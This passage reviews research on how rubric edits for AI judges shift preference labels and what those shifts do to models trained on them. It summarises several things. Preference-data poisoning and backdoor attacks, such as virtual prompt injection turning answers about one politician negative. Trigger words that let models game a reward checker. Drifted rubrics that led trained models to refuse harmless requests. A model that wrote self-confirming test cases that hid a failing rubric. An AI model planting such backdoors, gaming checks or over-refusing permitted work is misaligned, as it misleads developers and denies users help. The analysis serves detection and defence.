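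The other baseline had a language model generate rubrics from writing guidelines without any feedback on their performance. Target agreement fell by 4.7 points on Ultra-Real, 2.9 on Ultra-Creative, 2.4 on SafeRLHF-RMB and 2.1 on Anthropic-SafeRLHF. Ding and colleagues print one such rubric for helpfulness and treat its effect as evidence that drift can emerge without adversarial optimization. But here too, they chose the final rubric for its low target agreement, from as many as 30 candidates.

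Picking the worst candidate could by itself produce falls of this size. Suppose that 30 generated rubrics leave target agreement unchanged on average, but their individual effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The worst of the 30 would then lower agreement by about two standard deviations, or 4.7 points. A developer who picked one of them without looking at the target domain would be as likely to improve agreement there as to reduce it. Averaging over all the candidates that passed the benchmark check would measure accidental drift, since the worst candidate shows only how much a careless or hostile choice could lower agreement.

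The printed rubric rewards depth and useful extra context, which is nearly the opposite of the preference for brevity in the rubrics from the deliberate search. Rubrics that lean in either direction can apparently lower agreement on these domains, where the judge was initially only about 10 points better than guessing.

Asgari and colleagues provide better evidence that rubric edits can lower agreement by accident. They had language models repeatedly review rubrics for gaps and ambiguity. In one test, the rubrics were checklists for grading security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems, with separate checks for each system. A revision by Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed no verdicts on the 36 labeled reports from four of the systems, so a regression test accepted it. On the other eight, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%.

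The percentages come from only 24 correct reports, of which 23 passed before the revision and 17 after. The mechanism is still clear. Each system had its own checks, so the labeled reports could not test the checks that went wrong. A developer who keeps a separate rubric for each topic and tests only some of them runs the same risk.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar failure with human labels. A model reviewed a rubric for judging whether summaries were consistent with the conversations they described. After the second round, the rubric passed only one fewer consistent summary in the calibration set, and the change again passed the regression test. On separate data, the accepted rubric passed 58.8% of consistent summaries, down from 78.4%. It had become stricter rather than simply worse, since it also caught slightly more of the inconsistent summaries (85.7%, up from 81.6%).

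Both tests used pass-or-fail checklists, so accidents in preference labels may be smaller.

Careful edits to individual clauses can have much smaller effects. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without using human labels. After the edits, the judges agreed more with one another on a set of news summaries. Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation from −1 to 1), changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

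On a medical benchmark, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The procedure had edited only five of the 34 criteria, so agreement on those five could have changed more than the overall figure shows. Han and Kim also chose clauses for their ambiguity rather than their topic.

Small calibration sets make accidental bias more likely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on ten cases, and the tuned judge fitted those cases rather than human judgment in general. Ten cases can easily miss a whole topic, so an editor with no labels from the target domain could unintentionally add a biased clause that the benchmark would not detect.

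## Do the shifted labels change the trained model, and only on that topic?

Shifted labels can change the trained model. In every comparison Ding and colleagues made, models trained on labels from a drifted rubric did worse than models trained on labels from the original rubric. It is less clear whether such a change stays on one topic. The models trained on drifted-rubric labels also got worse on benchmark requests, but the drifted rubrics weren't limited to one topic. In an older experiment, tampering with training data about a single topic hardly changed answers on neighboring topics.

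### Errors in one direction and errors in both

Suppose a training set contains 100 comparisons between an answer that states a dose and one that refers the user to a pharmacist, and the dose is the right choice in 80 of them. A judge that flips 30% of the labels at random flips about 24 of the 80 labels for the dose and 6 of the 20 for the referral. These errors partly cancel, so about 62 labels still favor the dose. If a biased clause also causes 30 errors, but all toward the referral, 50 labels favor the dose.

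| Wrong labels | Labels for the dose, random errors | Labels for the dose, all errors toward the referral |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 74 | 70 |
| 20% | 68 | 60 |
| 30% | 62 | 50 |
| 40% | 56 | 40 |

If $q$ is the true share of comparisons in which the dose is better, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change it to a share $q'$ that satisfies

$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

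Random errors weaken the preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Errors in one direction subtract directly from $q$, so they reverse the preference once they affect more than $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the labels, which is 30% in this example.

DPO learns from thousands of different comparisons, but the same logic applies to its training steps. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for a simple class of models, flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient (its pull on the model's parameters) by a fixed amount:

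$$\Delta g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

Here $o_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the original label, and $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. If 400 flips all favor referrals, their pulls toward referrals add up. If 400 random flips are each equally likely to favor or disfavor a feature such as a friendly greeting, the typical net effect is about $\sqrt{400} = 20$ flips' worth. For larger neural networks, the size of each pull changes during training.

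Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated label flips at rates from 10% to 40%, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, which averaged about 0.15 radians with correct labels. Under standard DPO, it averaged 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips.

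Developers can correct for random flips if they know the error rate. The correction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This correction treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, which is false when a clause causes the errors. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, it brought the strength of the learned preference closer to its true value but barely changed either angle.

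Collecting more labels doesn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that independent errors average out as a dataset grows, but a shift shared by many raters does not. The paper is about human raters under stress and has no experiment, but its argument applies at least as well to a biased clause, because the same clause is used for every label on the topic.

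Consistent errors can still act like noise, such as when a judge always errs in favor of the response it reads first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that errors favoring one label position are equivalent to random flips, provided each position is equally likely to hold the better response. Errors can teach the model a new preference only if they favor some kind of content.

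Random label errors also harm the trained model. Luo and colleagues used DPO to train a small Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, some with flipped labels, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on correct labels. It won 45.9% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Reward models may tolerate random errors better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels random still scored 75.7% on a benchmark where guessing scores about 50%.

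### Models trained under the original and the drifted rubric

Ding and colleagues ran their training experiments on two of their domain pairs, Ultra-Real for helpfulness and Anthropic-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. The Qwen judge labeled 20,000 existing comparisons from each domain twice, once under the original rubric and once under the drifted one. The researchers then trained small open models of about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on each set of labels. For harmlessness they chose "uncensored" models so that earlier safety training would interfere less with the result.

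The training data was target data only, benchmark data only, or both together. Each trained model answered 1,000 new requests per domain, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers from the two versions. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the version trained on drifted labels, with ties counted as half, for the 8-billion-parameter models. If the rubric had made no difference, the figures would be close to 50%.

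| Training data | Test requests | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The sampling error on 1,000 requests is about 1.6 points, so even 43.1% is clearly below 50%. Differences between training runs probably don't explain the results either. When Luo and colleagues repeated standard DPO three times per setting, the standard deviation of the win rates stayed below 2 points.

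Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, gave similar results on target requests, with win rates around 40%. The models trained on drifted labels were often no better than the same models before DPO, and sometimes worse.

The changes in behavior match the drifted rubrics' preferences for brevity and less engagement. The model trained for helpfulness sometimes gave a one-token answer where a brief explanation would have been more useful. The model trained for harmlessness refused harmless requests or gave them very short replies. Ding and colleagues illustrate both behaviors with examples but don't give rates, so it is hard to say how noticeable either would be to an ordinary user.

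### Why benchmark-only training also did damage

Models trained only on the drifted rubrics' benchmark labels won just 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons on benchmark requests, even though those rubrics had kept their agreement on the benchmark. The effect was therefore not confined to the target domain.

Labels can change even when the agreement rate stays the same. On hh-rlhf, the harmlessness benchmark, agreement rose from 67.4% to 69.1%. At most 32.6% of the labels (those wrong before) went from wrong to right, and at most 30.9% (those wrong now) went from right to wrong, so between 1.7% and 63.5% of the labels changed.

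Those changes can leave the agreement figure the same and still shift the trained model in one direction. Suppose a rubric that favors brevity moves 2,000 of the 20,000 benchmark labels to the shorter answer, and the shorter answer was right in half of these cases. Agreement stays the same, but all 2,000 changes push the trained model toward shorter answers, including the 1,000 that corrected a mistake.

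This is probably what happened on the benchmark, though Ding and colleagues don't report how many labels changed. If so, the benchmark-only result doesn't show a change spreading from one domain to another, because the drifted rubric had altered the benchmark labels directly. Testing for spread would require training a model on target data alone and trying it on benchmark requests, and the DeepSeek-V3 comparisons don't include that combination.

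Training on mixed data weakly suggests that the effect of the target labels spreads to benchmark requests. Adding target data to the benchmark data lowered the win rate on benchmark requests from 43.1% to 39.7% for helpfulness and from 33.7% to 23.9% for harmlessness. But it also doubled the amount of training, which alone could have strengthened the effect of the benchmark labels.

A narrow clause would behave differently from these rubrics. If the judge applied the medicines clause only to medicines, any effect of the clause on the trained model's answers about recipes would have to come from the model generalizing from the medicines labels.

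### How far to trust the win rates

The helpfulness comparison is partly circular. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers using a prompt that listed the same qualities as the original rubric, including depth and level of detail, so a model trained to be brief will tend to lose to a model trained on those criteria. The win rate shows that the model moved away from the original rubric, which is what matters here, but it is weaker evidence that users would like the answers less.

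DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the drifted rubrics and judged the models' answers, but this is unlikely to explain why the models trained on drifted labels lost. If it preferred answers that fit those rubrics, that would have raised these models' win rates.

For each request in the comparison, each model wrote four answers and a reward model picked the best, so the compared answers weren't typical. For harmlessness, the reward model scored answers by how much harm they might do, so it could well have picked a refusal even when the other three answers were helpful. This selection may have exaggerated the difference between the models or hidden part of it.

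Finally, the models were small and are now old. Larger models might be less affected by a modest number of shifted labels, or they might learn the pattern faster.

### Earlier attacks on one group or topic

Researchers studied targeted label errors in image and text classifiers before chatbots were common. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack that adds a few mislabeled examples from one group to a training set. They measured target damage, the loss of accuracy on that group, and collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on everything else. In one image dataset, 126 added examples raised the error rate on the chosen group to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

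*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that treats each group entirely separately will adopt the group's most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of the group's labels controls the prediction. Real classifiers also draw on similar examples from other groups, which offers some protection. In tests on internet comments, even strong attacks lowered accuracy on the smallest groups by only about 4% on average.

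Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In one group of 314 comments, the same attack lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2% and a larger model's by 82%. Larger models seem better able to learn a separate rule for a small group, including a wrong one. If chatbots behave similarly, a biased clause on a narrow topic could affect a large model more than the small ones in Ding and colleagues' experiments. This extrapolates from classifiers far smaller than any current chatbot.

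*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. A model with an implanted "virtual prompt" answers questions on one topic as if each question included a hidden instruction. Replacing 52 of 52,000 training examples raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

Yan and colleagues also checked nine neighboring topics for each target, using 520 altered examples. When the target was Biden, negative answers about him rose by 44.5 percentage points, but negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by only 1.5 and about Donald Trump by 0.5. When the target was OpenAI, negative answers rose by 66 points for OpenAI and 5.3 for DeepMind, the most similar company tested. Answers tended to change slightly more on topics that were more similar to the target.

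The 52 examples were a tiny share of the training set but most of its material about Biden, since the original data had only seven instructions that mentioned him. The mix of examples within the topic mattered a great deal. Yan and colleagues kept the altered examples at 0.5% of the data and added ordinary examples on the same topic. When the ordinary examples made up 1% of the data, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%.

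A biased clause could be strong by this measure because it applies to every comparison on its topic. If 2% of 20,000 training comparisons concern medicines and the clause lowers agreement on them by 30 percentage points, it adds a net 120 wrong labels. That is 0.6% of the training set but 30% of the medicines comparisons. Correct labels on the other medicines comparisons would dilute the effect, as the ordinary examples did for Yan and colleagues. But where the clause applies and the judge follows it, no label favors a stated dose over a referral.

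Yan and colleagues changed the responses that the model learned to imitate, though, and a clause changes only which of two existing responses wins.

### How many preference labels it takes

Several studies have since poisoned preference data. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found a nearly log-linear relation between that share and how often the trained model mentioned an inserted name. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable than other methods, which again suggests that corrections for random errors don't protect against errors in one direction.

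Later results vary widely:

- *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used DPO on 2,000 comparisons, 200 of them poisoned, to insert a particular claim. The effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions, and the claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't change significantly.

- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model but only 7% on a Qwen model, and both models still improved on the benchmark.

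- *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Raising the poisoned share to 5% strengthened the targeted effect, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

The BenchDoor paper suggests that its success rates may be modest because DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred response likely. A model trained under the medicines clause might therefore learn to rank referrals above doses but still state a dose in most of its answers.

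None of these studies gives a label count that would apply to a clause, because their attackers inserted new content into the responses, whereas a rubric editor can only change which existing response wins. Ding and colleagues' experiment is closer, and their agreement figures imply a minimum number of changed labels if the training comparisons resembled the test comparisons. The 9.5-point fall in target agreement on Ultra-Real means that at least 1,900 of 20,000 labels changed, and the 7.1-point fall on Anthropic-SafeRLHF means that at least 1,420 did. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of one-directional label flips on a single topic and measured the effect on both that topic and neighboring ones.

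### When the judge scores new answers during training

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, so it can learn to produce whatever a faulty judge rewards, and a small initial error can grow.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how labeling errors affect training on arithmetic problems, using a checker that marked answers right or wrong. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it collapsed to 0.6%. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

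*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do harm at high rates. In one of the studies, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random.

The "python" result also shows that an error tied to one word can lead to a much broader behavior. The model learned to write Python-like code and then give an arbitrary number as the result, rather than just adding the word to otherwise normal answers.

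A model trained against the medicines clause could likewise learn to refer users to professionals in general, which would affect its answers about tax, pets or car repairs. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on other topics would be small, but they trained on fixed examples and their topics were easy to tell apart by name. Questions about medicines are harder to separate from questions about diet, supplements or first aid, so the habit is most likely to spread to those topics.

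## Which tests show that a clause has shifted the labels?

The most direct test is to label the same comparisons under the old and new rubrics, sort the changed labels by topic, and check whether the changes on any topic mostly go one way. If the judge follows the clause fairly often, a few dozen comparisons on its topic are enough. The alternatives are weaker or less well tested. When Ding and colleagues tried standard safeguards, most of the largest drift remained, and methods that work backward from finished labels would probably miss a clause about a small topic. No published study appears to have tried any of these tests on a rubric with a single biased clause added.

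### Labeling the same comparisons under both rubrics

To test the broad clause about medicines, a reviewer collects comparisons about medicines from the target domain and has the judge label each one under both rubrics. The reviewer then counts how many labels changed toward the referral and how many changed toward the stated dose.

This count needs no reference labels, only a note of which response refers the user to a pharmacist. That makes it practical in the target domain, where reference labels are scarce. But it shows only that the labels shifted, which could be an improvement. To find out whether the clause is biased, the reviewer needs reference labels for the changed comparisons alone. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses against the reference labels, agreement on $n$ comparisons changes by

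$$\Delta A_T = \frac{g - l}{n}$$

Unchanged labels don't affect $g$ or $l$, so if 11 of 40 labels changed, a pharmacist has to judge only those 11 comparisons, ideally without knowing which rubric favored which response.

The reviewer should also decide in advance which feature of the responses defines the direction of a shift. For the medicines clause, the feature is obvious from the text. For a complete rewrite, or a topic nobody suspects, the reviewer could check several features, such as which response is longer, which refuses and which recommends a professional, but each extra feature adds another chance of a false alarm.

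### How many changed labels are enough

The coin-toss reasoning applied earlier to six lost labels is called a sign test. If the edit has no consistent effect, the probability that $k$ changes all go the same way, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

Five changes give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so six are enough for significance at the usual threshold of 0.05 for one topic that the reviewer named in advance.

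A reviewer who checks fifty topics at that threshold could expect up to two or three false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. Ten changes, all in one direction, are too few to meet it (p = 0.002), but eleven are enough (p = 0.00098). If the reviewer also checks four features on each topic, there are 200 tests, and thirteen such changes are needed. Broad searches are therefore practical, provided the changes are nearly all in one direction.

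Some changes will usually go the other way, and the requirement rises with each of them:

| Changes in the opposite direction | Changes needed for one named topic | Changes needed for fifty topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |

The number of comparisons needed depends on how often the clause changes a label. At a rate of 30%, a reviewer needs an average of about 20 comparisons to see six changes and about 37 to see eleven. With only that many comparisons, the reviewer would see too few changes almost half the time. An 80% chance of seeing enough takes about 25 comparisons for six changes and 44 for eleven. At a rate of 10%, the averages rise to 60 and 110. The reviewer can raise the rate by choosing comparisons in which one response states a dose and the other refers the user to a pharmacist, since the clause doesn't favor either response in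 other comparisons.

These numbers are small compared with what a general accuracy check needs. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which evaluates ways to reduce bias in judges, uses McNemar's test to compare gains with losses. With 400 comparisons, the test needs roughly 40 to 50 gains and losses in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, because changes normally go both ways. If there are 45 changes, they must split at least 30 to 15 to be significant at 0.05. When a clause pushes every change in one direction, the shift can be detected with far fewer changes.

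### Separating the clause from the judge's own noise

Judges change some labels even when the rubric stays the same. In a second pilot, *Pinned and Still Unstable* had two judges compare answers to 80 prompts ten times each. Average flip rates ranged from 2.9% to 7.6%. Between 76% and 93% of items received the same verdict in all ten runs, and the rest flipped roughly a third of the time.

A single noise rate for the whole benchmark will mislead the reviewer if the unstable items cluster in one topic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on twelve questions. The rates ranged from 28% to 46% on the three coding questions and from 0% to 4% on the three knowledge questions. Three questions per category are too few to establish a pattern, but the gap is reason enough to measure noise separately for each topic.

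Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a benchmark that separates the effect of wording from the noise between identical runs. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: checking a fact, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant passage and choosing the better response. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded instruction meant to have the same meaning. Agreement between identical runs is the baseline, and the effect of rewording is how far agreement across the two wordings falls below it.

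On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on facts, 4.5 on preferences and 3.4 on relevance. Once the analysis allowed for related models from the same developer, only the drops on coherence and facts clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold that the researchers treat as meaningful. No one independent checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so part of the drop could reflect real differences in meaning.

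Without the baseline, a reviewer would blame the new wording for changes that would have happened anyway. A noisy judge can also hide a real effect. Suppose the judge picks the referral with probability $p$ under the old rubric and $q$ under the new one. Two runs under the old rubric agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, two runs under the new one with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and one run of each with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

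$$-(p-q)^2$$

If a clause moves a steady judge's chance of giving a label from 5% to 95%, measured agreement falls by 81 points. If it moves an erratic judge's chance from 30% to 70%, agreement falls by only 16 points, even though the balance of labels still changes a lot. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. In a pilot they discarded, a wrong setting lowered the repeat rate to 86.4% and hid the whole effect. Counting the direction of changes loses less information because it doesn't square the difference between $p$ and $q$, as the drop in agreement does.

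The baseline also depends on how the team runs the judge. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings. In an agent harness that sent the items in batches of fifty, it repeated only 68.4% of them. The measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points in the harness, even though the judge was less reliable there. A reviewer should therefore run the test in the same setup that produces the training labels.

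For the medicines clause, this means labeling every comparison at least twice under each rubric. Suppose a rerun of the old rubric changes 16 of 200 labels, eight each way, and the new rubric changes 30, of which 22 move toward the referral. About half of the 30 changes would probably have happened without the edit. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance with probability 0.016. That is convincing if the reviewer named medicines in advance, but not if medicines was one of fifty topics tested.

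Noise alone should move labels equally often in both directions, so it rarely creates a one-way pattern. Running the old rubric again after the new one helps to detect other causes. If the labels in this rerun move mostly in one direction, something besides noise has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model.

Another control would be the old rubric with a neutral sentence added. If the medicines labels shift by the same amount under that rubric, the content of the clause is not the cause. The ShieldGemma experiment on reclaimed slurs had no such control.

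The sign test assumes independent comparisons. Ten response pairs that all answer the same question about paracetamol are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so the reviewer should use many different requests.

### Three safeguards against drifted rubrics

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards that require no labels from the target domain:

- Example judgments. The judge sees two or four comparisons with verdicts that match the reference labels.
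- A three-judge vote. Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 all apply the drifted rubric, and the majority decides.
- A second benchmark. A rubric must keep its agreement on two benchmarks instead of one.

The table shows how far agreement on the target domain still fell, in percentage points, compared with Qwen3-14B under the original rubric.

| Safeguard | SafeRLHF-RMB | Ultra-Real | Anthropic-SafeRLHF | Ultra-Creative |
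|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Example judgments | 25.3 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Three-judge vote | 25.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Second benchmark | 27.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The second benchmark helped most on helpfulness, where it removed about half the fall. It did not help on SafeRLHF-RMB, because the drifted rubric did better than the original on the extra benchmark, raising Qwen's agreement on RewardBench's safety items from 86.9% to 89.2%. Most of those items call for a refusal, so a rubric that favors plain refusals should do well on them. A second benchmark helps only if it includes the kind of comparison the rubric gets wrong.

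Even the better results may be optimistic, because Ding and colleagues only chose again from the rubrics they had already found. If they had repeated the search with both benchmarks as a constraint, they might well have found a worse rubric.

Example judgments had mixed effects. With four examples, Gemma's agreement on the SafeRLHF-RMB target rose from 60.5% to 67.8%, still far below the 82.2% it had under the original rubric. With two examples, its agreement on Ultra-Real fell from 58.3% to 51.2%. The examples did not come from the target domain, so they could not show the judge how to handle the comparisons it was getting wrong.

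The vote did little because all three judges had the same drifted rubric. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but a biased clause pushes every judge in the same direction. Suppose each of three judges follows the clause with probability $q$, independently of the others. The majority follows it with probability

$$q^2(3 - 2q)$$

Voting reduces this to 0.22 if $q$ is 0.3, but raises it to 0.65 if $q$ is 0.6 and to 0.97 if $q$ is 0.9. When judges usually follow a biased clause, voting makes the bias more consistent.

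Judges also share many errors that don't come from a biased rubric. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. The smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% on an adversarial benchmark with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families under a shared prompt does not restore independence.

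The comparison for the three-judge vote is also imperfect, because it sets three judges with the drifted rubric against Qwen alone with the original. If three judges with the original rubric would have beaten Qwen, the vote recovered even less than the table suggests.

A few labels from the target domain would have been far more useful. On 40 comparisons from RMB, a 27.9-point drop means about eleven more losses than gains. Even a split of 14 losses to 3 gains would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

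### How checklists drift when models revise them

When a rubric is a checklist, the judge's answer to each check can show which part of the rubric caused a wrong verdict. Asgari and colleagues studied this with security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. Each system has an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. The researchers wrote nine reports per system, three correct and six flawed. A flawed report might miss a problem, invent one, place it on the wrong resource or exaggerate its impact.

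One flawed report for each system omits a real problem that the rubric's writers had never seen, because the researchers added it to the inventory later. These unplanned misses test whether a rubric can catch an error nobody anticipated. A report has to pass every check. The researchers repeated the main tests on two datasets with human labels: SummEdits, which covers summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth, which covers answers and summaries based on source documents.

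The content of the checks mattered most. Six handwritten checks per system passed 95.8% of correct reports, but twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.2%. Both sets caught every flawed report in that test. The model's checks failed reports for omitting things the task did not require, such as advice on how to fix each problem.

When an output must pass every check, mildly strict checks can together reject many correct outputs, even if no single check looks unreasonable. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs independently, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass. Under another model-written rubric, allowing one failed check raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%.

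Overall accuracy can hide this problem. That rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports and failed 98.6% of flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced one. The same can happen on any topic where most reference labels are the same, so reviewers should report wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

Asgari and colleagues then had models review the rubrics for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds, without labels. Starting from the handwritten rubric, two runs with Opus reduced the share of correct reports that passed from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%. Claude Haiku 5.5 also reduced it to 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 63.9%. The models mostly added requirements about fixing problems, although fixing problems was never part of the task.

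A second starting rubric drifted in the opposite direction. It was a model-written rubric that Opus had revised once after seeing 36 labeled reports, adding an open question about whether the report mentions every other real weakness. This question caught all the unplanned misses. In later rounds without labels, Opus removed the question as too vague, and the catch rate fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet replaced the question with a list of expected items, which also reduced the rate to 25.0%.

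Keeping the number of checks fixed did not prevent the drift. Restricting the model to deleting or merging checks prevented it on the security reports, but on SummEdits the share of consistent summaries that passed still fell from 78.4% to 70.6%.

In a separate experiment, tests written by the same model that revised the rubric did not expose the problem. The model wrote sample reports with intended verdicts and revised the rubric whenever the judge disagreed. The judge matched the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, yet the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had written its passing examples to its own standard. If one model drafts a clause about medicines and writes the test cases, success on those cases is weak evidence of what pharmacists would prefer.

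### Crediting each check for its verdicts

Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value to find which checks are responsible. This method from game theory divides a result among the players who produced it, which here are the checks. The calculation adds the checks to the rubric one at a time, in every possible order, and records how often each one turns a pass into a fail.

For a rubric in which every check must pass, the answer is simple. Let $F_i$ be the set of checks that output $i$ fails. The first of these checks to enter the rubric changes the verdict, and each is equally likely to come first. The share of check $j$ is therefore

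$$\phi_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/|F_i| & \text{if } j \in F_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A check's catch credit is the sum of its shares over the flawed outputs, and its false-fail blame is the sum over the correct outputs. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed output.

In this invented example, a rubric has three checks. Check A requires accuracy, and check B requires relevance. Check C is a topic-conditional clause. If a question is about doses, it requires the response to refer the user to a pharmacist instead of giving a dose.

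| Answer | Reference verdict | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong paracetamol dose | Flawed | A, C | ½ each |
| Vague advice on storing a syrup | Flawed | B | B: 1 |
| Ordinary ibuprofen dose for a user on warfarin, with no factual error | Flawed | C | C: 1 |
| Correct paracetamol dose | Correct | C | C: 1 (blame) |
| Correct advice on storing a syrup | Correct | none | none |

Check C has 1.5 points of credit, one unique catch and 1 point of blame. It catches the dangerous ibuprofen answer but also rejects a good answer about paracetamol. Agreement alone would combine these two effects, while the separate scores show that the clause needs a narrower condition.

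By the same calculation, 78 of the 186 checks that the models deleted during their reviews had caught something no other check caught, and only 2 were to blame for any mistake.

These scores give a check no credit or blame if no labeled output triggers it, so a clause about medicines looks harmless in a test set with no outputs about medicines. The formula also requires a separate answer to every check, but a judge that compares two responses under an ordinary rubric returns only a preference label. A team with such a rubric can instead remove the clause and label the comparisons again.

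### Four gates for rubric edits

Asgari and colleagues also tested four gates, which are rules for accepting or rejecting a proposed edit. They applied each gate to ten series of revisions, using labels from some systems or reports and testing on others:

- The regression gate accepts a revision if results on labeled reports barely worsen. It rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it accepted the Sonnet revision described earlier, which changed no verdicts on the labeled systems but failed many more correct reports on the others.

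- The provenance gate freezes every check that came from a person or from labels. It also blocks any new check that fails more than half of all reports. This kept the coverage check in every series, but some harmful additions failed fewer reports and got through. In one series, the share of correct reports that passed fell to 83.3%.

- The Shapley gate blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check with blame. It kept the pass rate for correct reports between 83.3% and 100% when the series began with handwritten rubrics. But it caught only 25% to 50% of unplanned misses in the other series. Each system had just one such report, and the researchers withheld its label when they scored it, so no remaining label showed that the coverage check was needed.

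- The combined gate applies the Shapley and provenance rules together. It caught every unplanned miss and passed 91.7% to 95.8% of correct reports in the handwritten series. It failed once, when Sonnet rewrote the coverage check so heavily that the software treated it as a new check. The pass rate for correct reports in that series fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

The results on human labels were less consistent. The table shows a rubric taught from labels, before and after two rounds of unrestricted review by Opus.

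| Gate | SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught | RAGTruth: faithful responses passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 78.4% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| No gate | 58.8% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 94.6% |
| Regression | 58.8% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Provenance | 62.7% | 85.7% | 53.6% | 94.6% |
| Shapley | 64.7% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 83.9% |
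| Combined | 68.6% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 91.1% |

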